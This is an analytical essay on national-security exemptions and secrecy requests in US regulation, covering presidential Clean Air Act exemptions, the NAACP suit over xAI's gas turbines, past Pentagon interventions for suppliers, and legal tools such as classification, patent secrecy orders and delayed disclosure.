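The president granted the exemptions in batches, through proclamations with lists of plants attached. Just Security's *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions* (2026), an essay by a lawyer who is suing the government on behalf of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), gives most of the counts in this table. The figure of eleven coke plants comes from a complaint published by Earthjustice, a legal group on the same side.

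| Industry | Dates of exemptions | Plants exempted |
|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power | April and July 2025 | 71, about a third of the industry |
| Chemicals | July 2025 and July 2026 | 70 |
| Medical sterilisation | July 2025 | Nearly 45% of commercial sterilisers |
| Taconite, a type of iron ore | July 2025 | The whole industry |
| Copper smelting | October 2025 | One of two operating smelters |
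| Coke, a fuel for making steel | November 2025 | All eleven plants |

According to the NRDC lawyer, the proclamations are each little more than a page long and almost identically worded. Each states that the technology to implement the rule is not available and "does not exist in a commercially viable form", and that the exemption is in the interests of national security. None explains which technology a particular plant lacks. ProPublica found basic mistakes in some of them, including a Louisiana plant listed under Alabama and an entry for a plant that may not exist.

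*How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass*, a New York Times investigation (Lipton and Joselow, 2026), reports that the president had exempted 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico by October 2026. The reporters reviewed more than 10,000 pages of government documents and found that the necessary equipment was readily accessible and that companies had given little detail to support their security claims. About 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one of the plants.

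The exemption for coke ovens conflicts most clearly with the government's own evidence. According to the lawyer writing in Just Security, the EPA concluded in an October 2025 rulemaking that these plants would not "face significant immediate compliance challenges". Six weeks later, the president found that the technology they needed was not available and exempted the whole industry. The lawyer has a side in the case, but the EPA's conclusion is on the public record.

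The government says that the EPA decides what plants can achieve when it writes a standard, while the president decides whether the technology is available. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) calls any disagreement over the facts "a difference in perspective between the President and EPA". That explanation doesn't fit the coke ovens very well, because the plants surely would have had immediate trouble complying if the technology did not exist in a usable form.

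### The supply-chain argument

The administration argues that pollution rules could close plants the country depends on. A White House spokesperson told ProPublica that "critical industries would no longer be able to operate" under the standards, and that some of the required technology did not exist. The proclamation for sterilisers is based on the need to protect the supply of sterile medical equipment. Hospitals can't operate without it, and having to import it during a war would be dangerous. Trump has also declared a national energy emergency, partly over fears that AI companies won't get enough electricity, so there is a security argument for exempting coal plants too.

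Some plants may well have deserved more time. A factory that can buy a filter could still miss a deadline if installation takes two years, and the Department of Justice argues that time has to be considered when judging whether a technology is available. But the case for more time depends on the plant. ProPublica reports that several utilities had publicly said they were already installing controls to meet the new standards. In the lawsuit over sterilisers, the plaintiffs allege that one exempted facility sterilises only spices and other food products.

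The Clean Air Act also offers a narrower alternative to exemption. Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) points out that the EPA can give a plant up to one more year if the plant needs the time to install controls. The plaintiffs add that many of the duties for chemical plants involve working practices, such as checking pumps for leaks, that need no new technology. The government replies that "technology" can include methods of working. Even if that is right, a chemical company would struggle to show that leak checks are unavailable.

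People living near the plants bear the risk of the exemptions. The new rules required chemical plants, sterilisers and steel facilities to monitor their property lines for cancer-causing gases by 2027 and to fix leaks above certain levels. In April 2026 an exempted steriliser near Richmond, Virginia, leaked 580 pounds of ethylene oxide, according to Lipton and Joselow. Its state permit allows 400 pounds a year. The exemption probably did not cause the leak, since the monitoring deadline was still months away, but the leak is the kind of failure the monitors were supposed to detect.

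### The government's argument that courts may not check

Environmental groups have filed five lawsuits, and the government's main defence is that courts have no power to review the president's findings. The Department of Justice notes that the Clean Air Act specifies which decisions people may challenge in court and does not include these exemptions. Congress asked for a report on each exemption, which suggests that it meant to check them itself. The department also warns that a judge who reviewed the facts would have to study the whole chemical industry and its links to national security. In its view, a court could at most ask whether the president made the two findings, not whether they were true.

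The plaintiffs say that this would make the statute's conditions worthless, because a president could exempt any plant by reciting the right words. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who filed a brief supporting them, called the chemical plants' proclamation "a cartoon version of presidential authority", according to E&E News' *Whitehouse files court brief against EPA pollution exemptions* (2026). The plaintiffs' argument about the law's purpose is more convincing, since Congress had no reason to write two conditions if neither made any difference. The government may still win, because American courts are reluctant to second-guess a decision that a statute gives to the president.

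No court had ruled on whether the exemptions were lawful by August 2026, when the NRDC lawyer described the cases. Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026) reports that a judge ruled in October against the administration's attempt to end a suit over xAI's turbines, but that decision concerned a different power. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Panel Skeptical of Trump EPA's Steel Pollution Exemption* (2026) reports that appeal judges seemed ready at a hearing in May to strike down a delay that the EPA itself gave to steel mills under another part of section 112, because the agency had not justified it properly. An agency generally has to give a court its reasons, but the government argues that the president does not.

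The first lawsuit, over the coal plants, shows that a claim can go untested even without a ruling on that question. The groups sued in June 2025. In September the judge paused the case because the EPA was reconsidering the pollution rule, and in November he refused to restart it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*. The EPA completed its rollback of the rule in February 2026, which ProPublica says effectively made the coal exemptions permanent. The court stayed the case again in March. The power companies got lasting relief without having to prove that the pollution controls were unavailable.

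## Choosing who decides when the government is also the customer

The president granted the coal plants' exemptions himself, so the EPA's scientists, who knew most about the equipment, had no say. An AI developer's request also raises the question of who should decide. That question is harder to answer when a government body, usually military or intelligence, buys or uses the developer's products, because this "customer agency" has its own interest in the outcome.

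### Four possible deciders

| Decider | What it knows best | What it gains from an exemption | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The regulator | What the rule protects and how the developer has behaved | Usually little, though it may want to avoid a fight | The head of government, the courts, the legislature |
| The customer agency | How it uses the product and what a delay would cost | The product, sooner and perhaps cheaper | Its minister, legislative committees and, rarely, the courts |
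| The head of government | The government's priorities as a whole | Political credit and a grateful company | Voters, the legislature and, reluctantly, the courts |
| A court | The law, and whatever the parties tell it | Nothing from the product | A higher court, or the legislature by changing the law |

A regulator's staff know what happens when companies ignore the rule, but they can't easily tell how badly an army needs a model. They also aren't always neutral. A state agency may hear from its governor about the jobs a data centre brings, and the president may be able to dismiss the head of a federal agency.

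The customer agency can identify which operation depends on the model. But its officials have to answer for late deliveries, not for the harm an exemption does to other people, such as asthma in a distant town. Even honest officials could therefore grant too many exemptions.

A head of government can weigh defence against clean air, and voters can remove a leader who does this badly. But no president has time to study a power plant, so the decision will rest on a summary written by someone the company may have lobbied.

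Judges have no stake in the product and must explain their decisions in public. But they can decide only the cases people bring, often after the damage has begun, and they tend to accept military officers' predictions. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the US Supreme Court lifted two limits on navy sonar training that a lower court had imposed to protect marine mammals. The Court relied heavily on sworn statements from senior officers. Even so, the navy had to defend its position in court, and the limits it had not challenged stayed in place.

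### Dividing the decision

None of the four has both military knowledge and independence from the deal. A government can get closer to having both if the security agency states the harm and the regulator decides on the exemption.

The agency might write that it needs a model on its classified network, that a two-week gap in access would leave a particular operation without it, and that no other supplier could fill the gap in time. It would not say whether the developer should be excused from an air permit, because the military has no special knowledge of that subject. The regulator would then ask whether the permit would cause the gap and whether a smaller concession would prevent it.

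The United States already does something similar with telecoms licences. When a company with foreign owners applies for one, the FCC can ask a committee of security agencies whether the company poses a risk. The committee gives its advice and the FCC decides. An executive order formalized this arrangement in 2020 and gave the committee 120 days for its initial review of each application.

Under the Endangered Species Act, by contrast, a committee of senior officials can exempt a federal project from the act's protections after weighing the benefits against the alternatives. But the committee must grant the exemption if the secretary of defense finds that national security requires it. The secretary therefore decides both whether security would be harmed and whether an exemption is the remedy, which leaves nothing for the officials who know about wildlife to decide.

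There are good objections to the split. The regulator may defer to the agency, as the FCC generally does on security questions, which would make the second decision a formality. That would matter less if the regulator deferred only on the harm and still examined the alternatives. A regulator might also refuse an exemption that soldiers urgently need. The head of government should therefore be able to overrule the regulator, but only in a signed document, so that legislators know whom to question. Neither step should hold up a short emergency exemption.

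### The xAI turbines in Mississippi

A lawsuit over xAI's power plant shows what can happen when nobody has settled who decides. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok and is now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, powers some of its computing with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just south of Memphis.

xAI had asked the state first, and in July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that the turbines would not need air permits. The regulator considered them mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay less than 12 months, as Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

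The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act's citizen suit provision, which lets private people take polluters to court. The plaintiffs allege that the companies installed 27 turbines without permits between August and December 2025, and that these could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of cancer-causing formaldehyde a year. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says on its page *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school.

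The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits, to order pollution controls and to impose fines. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continued. The plant was still growing, and by June xAI had 57 turbines there, according to court filings that Mississippi Today reported.

xAI replied in June that the turbines were mobile and therefore exempt, that the NAACP had no right to sue, and that suits by community groups were unconstitutional. These are ordinary legal defences. Any company with trailers full of turbines could have raised them, whether or not it had a military customer.

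The government brought the security argument into the case. On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the lawsuit as a plaintiff and then permanently dismiss all of it. *A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental law programme (EELP), says the United States had never before joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to demand its dismissal.

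The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) said the suit "threatens American national, economic, and energy security". In an attached declaration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He wrote that Grok was one of only three advanced models suitable for critical work on both secret and top-secret networks, and that its government version had features found in no other leading model.

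Stanley's main example came from the war with Iran. He said Grok, working through the military's targeting and intelligence software, Maven, had helped American forces fire "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". Terrill (2026) notes in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* that Stanley did not explain how military operators had used Grok in combat. Stanley also warned that without the plant, xAI would have less capacity to develop future versions of Grok.

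xAI made its own security argument on 12 October, in a brief to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. The government was asking that court to pause the lawsuit. The company wrote that American forces were relying on Grok "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict". It did not name the conflict, and it cited declarations already filed in the lower court, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026).

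The two sets of claims are easy to run together, so it helps to list them by author.

| Claim | Who made it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's continued operation is of paramount importance to national security | The government, through Stanley | 15 June |
| Grok helped forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours | The government, through Stanley | 15 June |
| Losing the plant would hold back later versions of Grok | The government, through Stanley | 15 June |
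| The suit threatens American leadership in AI and the energy it needs | The government, through the Justice Department | 15 June |
| The military relies on Grok for targeting in a current conflict | xAI | 12 October |
| An injunction would make Grok "effectively cease to function" | xAI | 12 October |

xAI's statement about targeting adds little to the government's evidence, because it rests on declarations from the lower court. A judge who read both papers might think that two witnesses agreed, when the company was largely repeating what its customer had said. The statement that Grok would stop working is different. The company runs the computers and should know, though it also warned of "billions of dollars in financial losses".

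### How far the security argument goes

Stanley's declaration is good evidence that the military uses and values Grok, but weaker evidence that Grok needs the turbines. The judge would need to know what share of the government version runs on power from Southaven and how long it could run on other supplies. The passages that the Justice Department quotes in its memorandum don't include these figures. Stanley did say that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens, or pieces of text, on the top-secret network each day, but that figure measures demand for AI in general, not how much electricity Grok needs from one plant.

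xAI's brief offers a reason for doubt. It says the Southaven facilities also support models from other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The company presented this as a sign of how many people a shutdown would hurt. But if the facilities serve so many users, xAI might be able to give military work priority when power is short. There could be technical or contractual obstacles to that, and the court could ask about them.

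The security argument also doesn't justify dismissing the whole lawsuit. The NAACP asked for fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, payable to the US Treasury. At the maximum rate, a violation lasting a year would cost about $45 million, a substantial penalty that would not shut down any turbines. An order to fit pollution controls one turbine at a time might not interrupt Grok either. The Justice Department nevertheless told the court that no relief, including fines, would be consistent with federal policy.

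If the court found that Grok needed the electricity, it could refuse to shut the plant and still hear the rest of the case. Judges weigh the public interest before they grant an injunction, which is how the navy won relief in *Winter*. The government filed evidence of military need but wanted the judge to dismiss the case without weighing that evidence or any other. It argued that she had "no adjudicatory role" once it asked for dismissal, and that courts should not review its reasons for declining to enforce a law.

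There is a serious constitutional argument behind this. The president's duty to carry out the laws includes deciding which violations to pursue, and prosecutors routinely drop cases for good reasons. Fines under the Clean Air Act punish wrongs against the public, and it is odd for a private group to demand them when the elected government thinks they would do harm. The Supreme Court has said that citizen suits are meant to "supplement rather than to supplant" government enforcement. The Justice Department argued that a suit the government opposes supplants it.

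But Congress had already specified how the government could stop a citizen suit. Private plaintiffs generally have to give notice before suing over emission limits, and they cannot proceed if federal or state officials are already "diligently prosecuting" the same violation. *DOJ Argues for Executive Control Over Citizen Suits*, an analysis by the environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond, calls the government's argument novel because the government had filed no enforcement action of its own. Officials could have sued xAI and reached a settlement that set a timetable for permits and kept Grok running. The Justice Department objected that this would force it to prosecute a case it didn't want to bring. That is true, but the settlement would also have given the public a timetable.

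The government relied on cases about the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue companies that defraud the government. That act expressly allows the government to end those suits, but the Clean Air Act has no equivalent provision.

### Where the regulator was

The Clean Air Act gives the EPA administrator the right to join a citizen suit. When the Justice Department filed its motion, the EPA told reporters that it was not a party and referred their questions to the department, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*. The department did not tell the court until July that the EPA administrator, Lee Zeldin, supported the motion. *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) describes the addition as correcting an apparent mistake.

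This may have been a paperwork error, but it fits the order in which the arguments appeared. The customer agency supplied the facts, the government's lawyers chose the remedy, and the regulator's support came three weeks later. Earthjustice says the EPA had ruled earlier in the year that turbines like these need permits before they can run. A regulator might still decide that military need outweighs that requirement, but it should explain its reasoning.

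Mississippi also had an interest in the outcome. Governor Tate Reeves wrote a letter supporting the government's motion, warning that a shutdown would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy". That is a legitimate concern for a governor, but it means the state's opinion on permits came from a government that wanted the plant to stay open.

### The October rulings

Judge Debra Brown had not ruled on the government's motion by 18 September, when the government treated her silence as a refusal, appealed, and asked the Fifth Circuit to halt the case. The appeals court declined because there was no ruling to review. Brown later held that the appeal was premature, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

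Brown ruled on 19 October that the EPA administrator could join the lawsuit but the government could not dismiss it. She found no "fairly possible" reading of the Clean Air Act that would let the government dismiss the case, and wrote that she did not share its "serious constitutional doubts", as quoted in Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). Because the ruling was about who had the power to end the case, Brown did not have to decide whether the military needed Grok, just as the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether the tariff emergencies were real.

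The judge had told the government to file a formal pleading by 23 October if it wanted to take part. It used the pleading to make a new claim against the NAACP, asking her to declare that the suit could not proceed over the government's objection. She had rejected this argument four days earlier. The government also strengthened its wording. In June it said the suit threatened "artificial-intelligence innovation" that "supports" military operations, and in October it said the suit threatened "Super Intelligence innovation that is essential to" them. It still cited Stanley's June declaration, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

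On 30 October Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines were not mobile sources under the federal rules that Mississippi's air plan adopts. The state regulator had "fairly notified" xAI that it considered them mobile sources, but its view did not bind the court. She also rejected the claim that citizen suits are unconstitutional, because the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves and so do not exercise the government's power. The case could go ahead, but she had not yet decided whether xAI owed penalties or had to shut anything down.

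By the end of October, the Fifth Circuit had refused to pause the case and had not addressed whether the government has a veto. Its judges disagree about citizen suits. In a 2024 pollution case against ExxonMobil, eight of them joined a dissent that warned of private plaintiffs usurping the executive's role. Seven saw no constitutional problem, partly because the government supported that suit. The government opposes this one, so it has a realistic chance of winning on appeal.

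A developer should be careful about relying on a letter from a friendly official. xAI had the state's written view before it installed the turbines at issue in the complaint, and it later had the Pentagon's support. Neither exempted it. The president can exempt plants from the Clean Air Act's toxic pollution standards, but that power would not cover the claims about construction permits.

### AT&T's customers in the Pentagon

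The Defense Department has intervened on behalf of a supplier before. In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, to make it give up Western Electric, its manufacturing arm. Western Electric also built military equipment and managed the Sandia nuclear weapons laboratory. During the Korean War the Defense Department asked for the case to be delayed.

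In July 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general that breaking up AT&T would damage national defence. The government settled in January 1956, letting the company keep Western Electric but requiring it to license its existing patents and stay out of most other businesses.

A House antitrust subcommittee chaired by Emanuel Celler later investigated the settlement. Its 1959 report found that AT&T had prepared the text of the Defense Department's plea. The department may well have agreed with every word, since it depended on AT&T's engineers. But the attorney general had reason to read the letter as the military's independent judgement, when it was partly AT&T's own argument.

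An official who receives a letter from a customer agency should ask who drafted it and what the agency checked for itself. Companies often supply technical facts to their customers, which is acceptable, but the letter should identify which facts came from the company. There is no evidence that xAI wrote Stanley's declaration, but a judge would be entitled to ask the same questions about it.

The second plea failed. The Justice Department had sued AT&T again in 1974, and in 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged it to drop the case, arguing that the country's strategic forces relied on a single, unified telephone network. William Baxter, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, refused. He was in charge because Attorney General William French Smith, a former director of an AT&T subsidiary, had recused himself from the case.

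AT&T settled in January 1982 and gave up its local telephone companies two years later. The Pentagon had identified a real problem, since a breakup would make generals deal with several companies instead of one. The settlement addressed this more narrowly than Weinberger had wanted, by requiring the local companies to provide a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The antitrust lawyers had found a way to solve the Pentagon's problem and still break up the monopoly.

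The two cases support dividing the decision, though they don't prove it always works. In the 1981 case, AT&T was in the middle of a trial and had its own reasons to settle. The White House also let Baxter continue, though the president could have ordered him to stop.

### Qualcomm and Juniper

In 2019 two US agencies publicly took opposite sides in a competition case against Qualcomm, which makes chips for mobile phones. The Federal Trade Commission had won a ruling that the way Qualcomm licensed its patents broke competition law. The Justice Department then asked an appeals court to suspend the ruling. It filed signed statements from defence and energy officials, who feared that weakening Qualcomm would let China lead in 5G networks. Because the statements were signed and filed in court, the FTC could answer them. The appeals court suspended parts of the ruling that August, noting that the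 government was divided, and overturned it in 2020 on grounds of competition law.

The public had less information in the case of Hewlett Packard Enterprise. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop the company from buying Juniper Networks, a rival maker of wireless equipment for offices. The department settled in June, days before the trial, on condition that the company sell one business and license some software. Press reports in July said that intelligence officials had argued for the deal because they thought a stronger American supplier would help counter China's Huawei. That could be a sound reason, but the reports came a month after the settlement, so competitors and customers had no chance to challenge it beforehand. The department also dismissed two senior antitrust officials in July, and one of them later alleged that lobbyists had corrupted the process.

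American law requires a judge to check whether an antitrust settlement is in the public interest. The judge can do this properly only if the government explains its reasons. If intelligence officials persuaded the Justice Department in private, the judge should at least receive their argument in writing, with any secrets in a sealed annex.

### Favours and punishments from the same office

A developer whose exemption depends on the executive's discretion has a reason to keep the executive happy. It may agree to sell a product on terms it would otherwise refuse, or keep quiet about a policy it thinks is dangerous. Its rivals may conclude that they need good relations with the executive too. All of this can happen without a corrupt bargain, because the company knows the executive can withdraw the exemption.

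The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 shows how much power a customer can have over a developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a contract with the Pentagon but would not allow the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and fire on targets without a human. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. After talks failed in February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation limits what defence contractors can do with Claude in their military work.

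The government had substantial reasons. Elected officials and military commanders are responsible for how the country fights, and they did not want a private company to hold a veto. The Pentagon said it did not intend to conduct unlawful surveillance. An army also needs to know that the tools it plans around will work, and the Pentagon argued that a supplier with its own limits might disable or alter a model during an operation.

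Those reasons plainly justify buying from someone else, but it is less clear that they justify the designation. The statute behind it concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system or use it to spy, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly during a contract negotiation. The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude on the government's terms, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a danger to the supply chain. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation made under a different law.

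Export controls can create a similar dependence. In 2025 the Commerce Department told the chipmaker Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell one of its processors to China. Nvidia later agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales in return for licences. Sharing the revenue did not reduce any threat the chips posed to national security.

Removing one supplier also makes the military more dependent on the others. Stanley told the Mississippi court in June that only three models were suitable for the military's most secret work. When there are fewer suitable models, each developer has a stronger argument that enforcing a law against it would put the country at too much risk. If the Pentagon wanted to avoid this, it would keep several suppliers in use, so that a regulator could refuse one of them without endangering an operation.

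Discretion lets a government quickly withdraw an exemption that a developer abuses, whereas a fixed legal right would be harder to take away. The law should keep this discretion but limit what the official may consider, for example by setting out the grounds for an exemption in advance and ruling out the developer's politics or its position in an unrelated contract dispute. The official can also record whether a rival in the same position would get the same exemption. If xAI deserves an exemption because the military depends on its computers, so does a competitor whose computers the military needs just as much, even if that competitor has recently criticised the president.

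## Answering requests for secrecy

Officials take less risk in granting secrecy than in granting an exemption, because the developer still has to run the test or write the report. But they can also grant secrecy carelessly, since few people will learn what the hidden document contained.

It helps if officials first find out whether the information is already secret by law. If the government has classified it, the developer may be committing a crime by handing it over. If not, secrecy is the developer's preference, perhaps a reasonable one, and officials can choose how much to allow.

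### When the government can classify a company's work

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the ordinary American rule for classifying information. Officials may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or commissioned it. The information must also fall into a listed category, such as military plans or intelligence methods, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could do. The order forbids officials from classifying anything to hide a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

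Suppose a developer trains a model with its own money and discovers that the model can hack into power stations. Under the ordinary rule, officials cannot classify that discovery because it belongs to the company. They could if the developer had done the work under a secret contract or used secret material from an agency. If the National Security Agency (NSA) ran a classified test on the model, the score could also be secret, but the results of the developer's own tests would not be.

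A developer that says its information is classified should be able to name the agency that classified it. Classified documents normally identify the classifier and give a date or event for declassification, and a company can often share those details without revealing the contents. When even the existence of a contract is secret, the official can ask the agency directly to confirm the claim.

The Atomic Energy Act is one of two older laws that can impose secrecy on private work. Under the act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment someone creates it, whoever that person works for. In 1979 the government invoked the act, and a judge blocked the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after other outlets printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the act can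 constitutionally stop a private writer from publishing.

A model that produced a workable bomb design might therefore create restricted data on its developer's computers. The act would give the developer a good legal reason not to publish that design, but no reason to withhold an answer about a computer virus.

The other law is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the government block publication of a patent application. As the Federation of American Scientists points out, the power extends to inventions that the government "does not own or control". But it applies only when someone files a patent application, so it doesn't cover training methods that a developer keeps as trade secrets.

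### How a secrecy order works

An inventor who does file goes through up to six steps.

1. **Filing.** The inventor applies for a patent. The application must describe the invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and the Patent Office would normally publish it.
2. **Review.** Patent Office staff look for sensitive subjects and send possible matches to defence agencies. The current list of subjects is classified. The 1971 list included solar generators and inflatable boats, according to Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*.
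3. **Order.** If the head of an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the commissioner for patents must issue a secrecy order. The inventor gets no patent while it lasts and may not disclose the invention. Breaking the order can lead to a fine, prison or loss of the application.
4. **Renewal.** In peacetime an order lasts one year, and the agency can renew it for up to a year at a time by stating that the national interest still requires it.
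5. **Compensation.** The inventor can claim for losses that the order causes, first from the agency and then in court.
6. **Appeal.** The inventor can petition for the order's removal and, after a refusal, appeal to the secretary of commerce.

The appeal is weak because the Patent Office forwards petitions to a defence agency, which decides them. *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a notice the office issued in November 2025, estimated that it would receive only five petitions a year to remove a secrecy order. Many inventors under these orders work for the government or its contractors and may have no objection. Others may not petition because, as Nestor notes, they may not know why the agency chose their invention. Nestor also cites a 1980 House report that called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

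The number of orders is rising. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, a table of Patent Office figures, shows 6,471 in force at the end of September 2024, up from 5,915 four years earlier. The government imposed 356 new orders in fiscal 2024 and lifted 40. For fiscal 2025, a speaker in *Your patent sucks* gives a total of 6,543, with 18 orders on private inventors.

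These orders impose different degrees of secrecy. The mildest type is meant to allow wide use of the technical data while preventing unlawful exports, and it accounted for 145 of the 350 new Defense Department orders in 2024. An inventor under an order can also petition for a permit to disclose the invention. So if an AI developer told a state regulator that a secrecy order prevented it from filing a report, the regulator could ask whether the developer had requested a permit.

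### The cryptography orders of 1978

In April 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions that protected private messages. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle had invented the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for radios and telephones. The NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it had reason to worry about good ciphers that anyone could buy.

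The inventors complained publicly, and Davida's university supported him. The government withdrew his order in June and Nicolai's in October. The NSA still wanted some control over published research, so its director, Bobby Inman, sought an agreement with the universities.

In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers voluntarily send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publishing them. The agency could ask for changes, and an advisory committee would consider disagreements, but an author could ignore the committee's advice and publish anyway. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers sent in their papers, while others refused. Open research continued, and its ciphers now protect online banking and shopping.

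The government imposed the 1978 orders on inventors who wanted to sell or publish their work, so the cases are not evidence that developers who ask for secrecy exaggerate. They also do not show that openness is always safe, since a published cipher, unlike an account of a break-in, mainly helps people protect themselves.

The cases show that a security agency can overestimate the danger of publication, and that protests from the people it silenced can correct the mistake. A developer that wants secrecy won't protest against getting it, so the official has to raise the kind of objections that Davida and Nicolai raised for themselves.

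### Four degrees of secrecy

If the government has not classified the information, an official can start with the least secret option in this table and move down only if that option would leave a serious danger.

| Option | What the developer does | Who learns the facts | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction with reasons | Publishes the document with some passages blacked out and explains why | Everyone, apart from the missing passages | A few details are dangerous |
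| Delayed publication | Publishes the document after a fixed period | Everyone, but later | The danger will pass, for example when companies fix a software flaw |
| Confidential filing | Gives the full document to the regulator alone | The regulator | The danger will last, and the regulator can act without publicity |
| Full classification | Shows the document only to people with clearance and a need to see it | A small number of officials and contractors | The document contains government secrets |

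The options can be combined. A developer might publish a redacted report immediately, give the regulator the full text, and restore the missing passages three months later. This would often be better than applying one option to the whole document, which could mean withholding thirty other pages because of one dangerous paragraph.

Regulators usually can't grant full classification, unlike the other forms of secrecy. A state has no power to classify a company's report, and a federal agency can do so only if the report meets the ownership or control test. Classification can also keep information from people who need it. If a model breaks into a hospital's computers and the government classifies the details, the hospital's own technicians may not be allowed to learn how the model got in. Where classification is unavoidable, someone with clearance should at least check the developer's compliance.

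### Redaction and confidential filing in California

SB 53 contains a useful model for redaction. When a developer publishes a safety framework or a report on a new model, it may remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted information for five years.

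The explanation matters because a reader can't challenge a bare claim such as "removed for national security." A developer could instead write that it had removed two paragraphs on how its staff gain access to model weights, because a thief could use them. A security expert could then judge whether two paragraphs on that subject were likely to help a thief, and a regulator could compare the redaction with those of other developers.

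The duty to keep the withheld text lets the state check later whether the developer was honest. If a model caused a disaster in the third year, investigators could seek the withheld passages and find out whether the developer had hidden a warning. Without the duty, the developer might have deleted them.

But the developer initially decides what to redact. The redaction clause does not require it to send the full text to the state or get anyone's approval, so a bad redaction could stand for years. California could improve the clause by letting officials inspect a sample of redacted documents at developers' offices. This would take some staff time but give developers a reason to be careful, without putting every secret in a state database.

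The clause also lets developers redact for commercial reasons, so a developer doesn't need a security argument to protect a trade secret. An official who sees "national security" given as the reason for redacting a passage about training methods should ask whether the developer's real concern is a competitor. The redaction might be lawful either way, but the reason matters if the developer later uses the same passage to justify a wider exemption.

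Developers send incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the public has no right to see them under the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the reports that doesn't identify the companies. The EU AI Act similarly requires regulators to protect the confidential information they receive.

The worry that a state's computers are easy to break into also applies to federal agencies. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, warned in its July 2026 paper *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

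### The AT&T delay

The US rule on cyberattacks against listed companies is a good example of delayed publication. Under the rule, which the securities regulator, the SEC, adopted in July 2023, a company must disclose an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would think it important.

The attorney general can delay the disclosure for up to 30 days by finding that it would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and telling the SEC so in writing. A second finding can add another 30 days. In extraordinary circumstances, a third can add a final 60, but only if the risk is to national security. The company would need an order from the SEC to wait any longer.

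AT&T used the rule in 2024, after thieves copied records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. The records listed the numbers that customers had contacted, mostly between May and October 2022, but not what people said or wrote.

| Date in 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14–25 April | Thieves copy the records from an outside cloud service |
| 19 April | AT&T learns that someone claims to have them |
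| 9 May | The Justice Department approves a first delay |
| 5 June | The department approves a second delay |
| 12 July | AT&T discloses the theft |

The disclosure came 64 days after the first approval, although the two delays were 30 days each, because the periods run from the day the company's report would have been due, not the day of the attorney general's finding. An official who writes a similar rule should state the starting point just as exactly, or a developer and a regulator could count the same 30 days differently.

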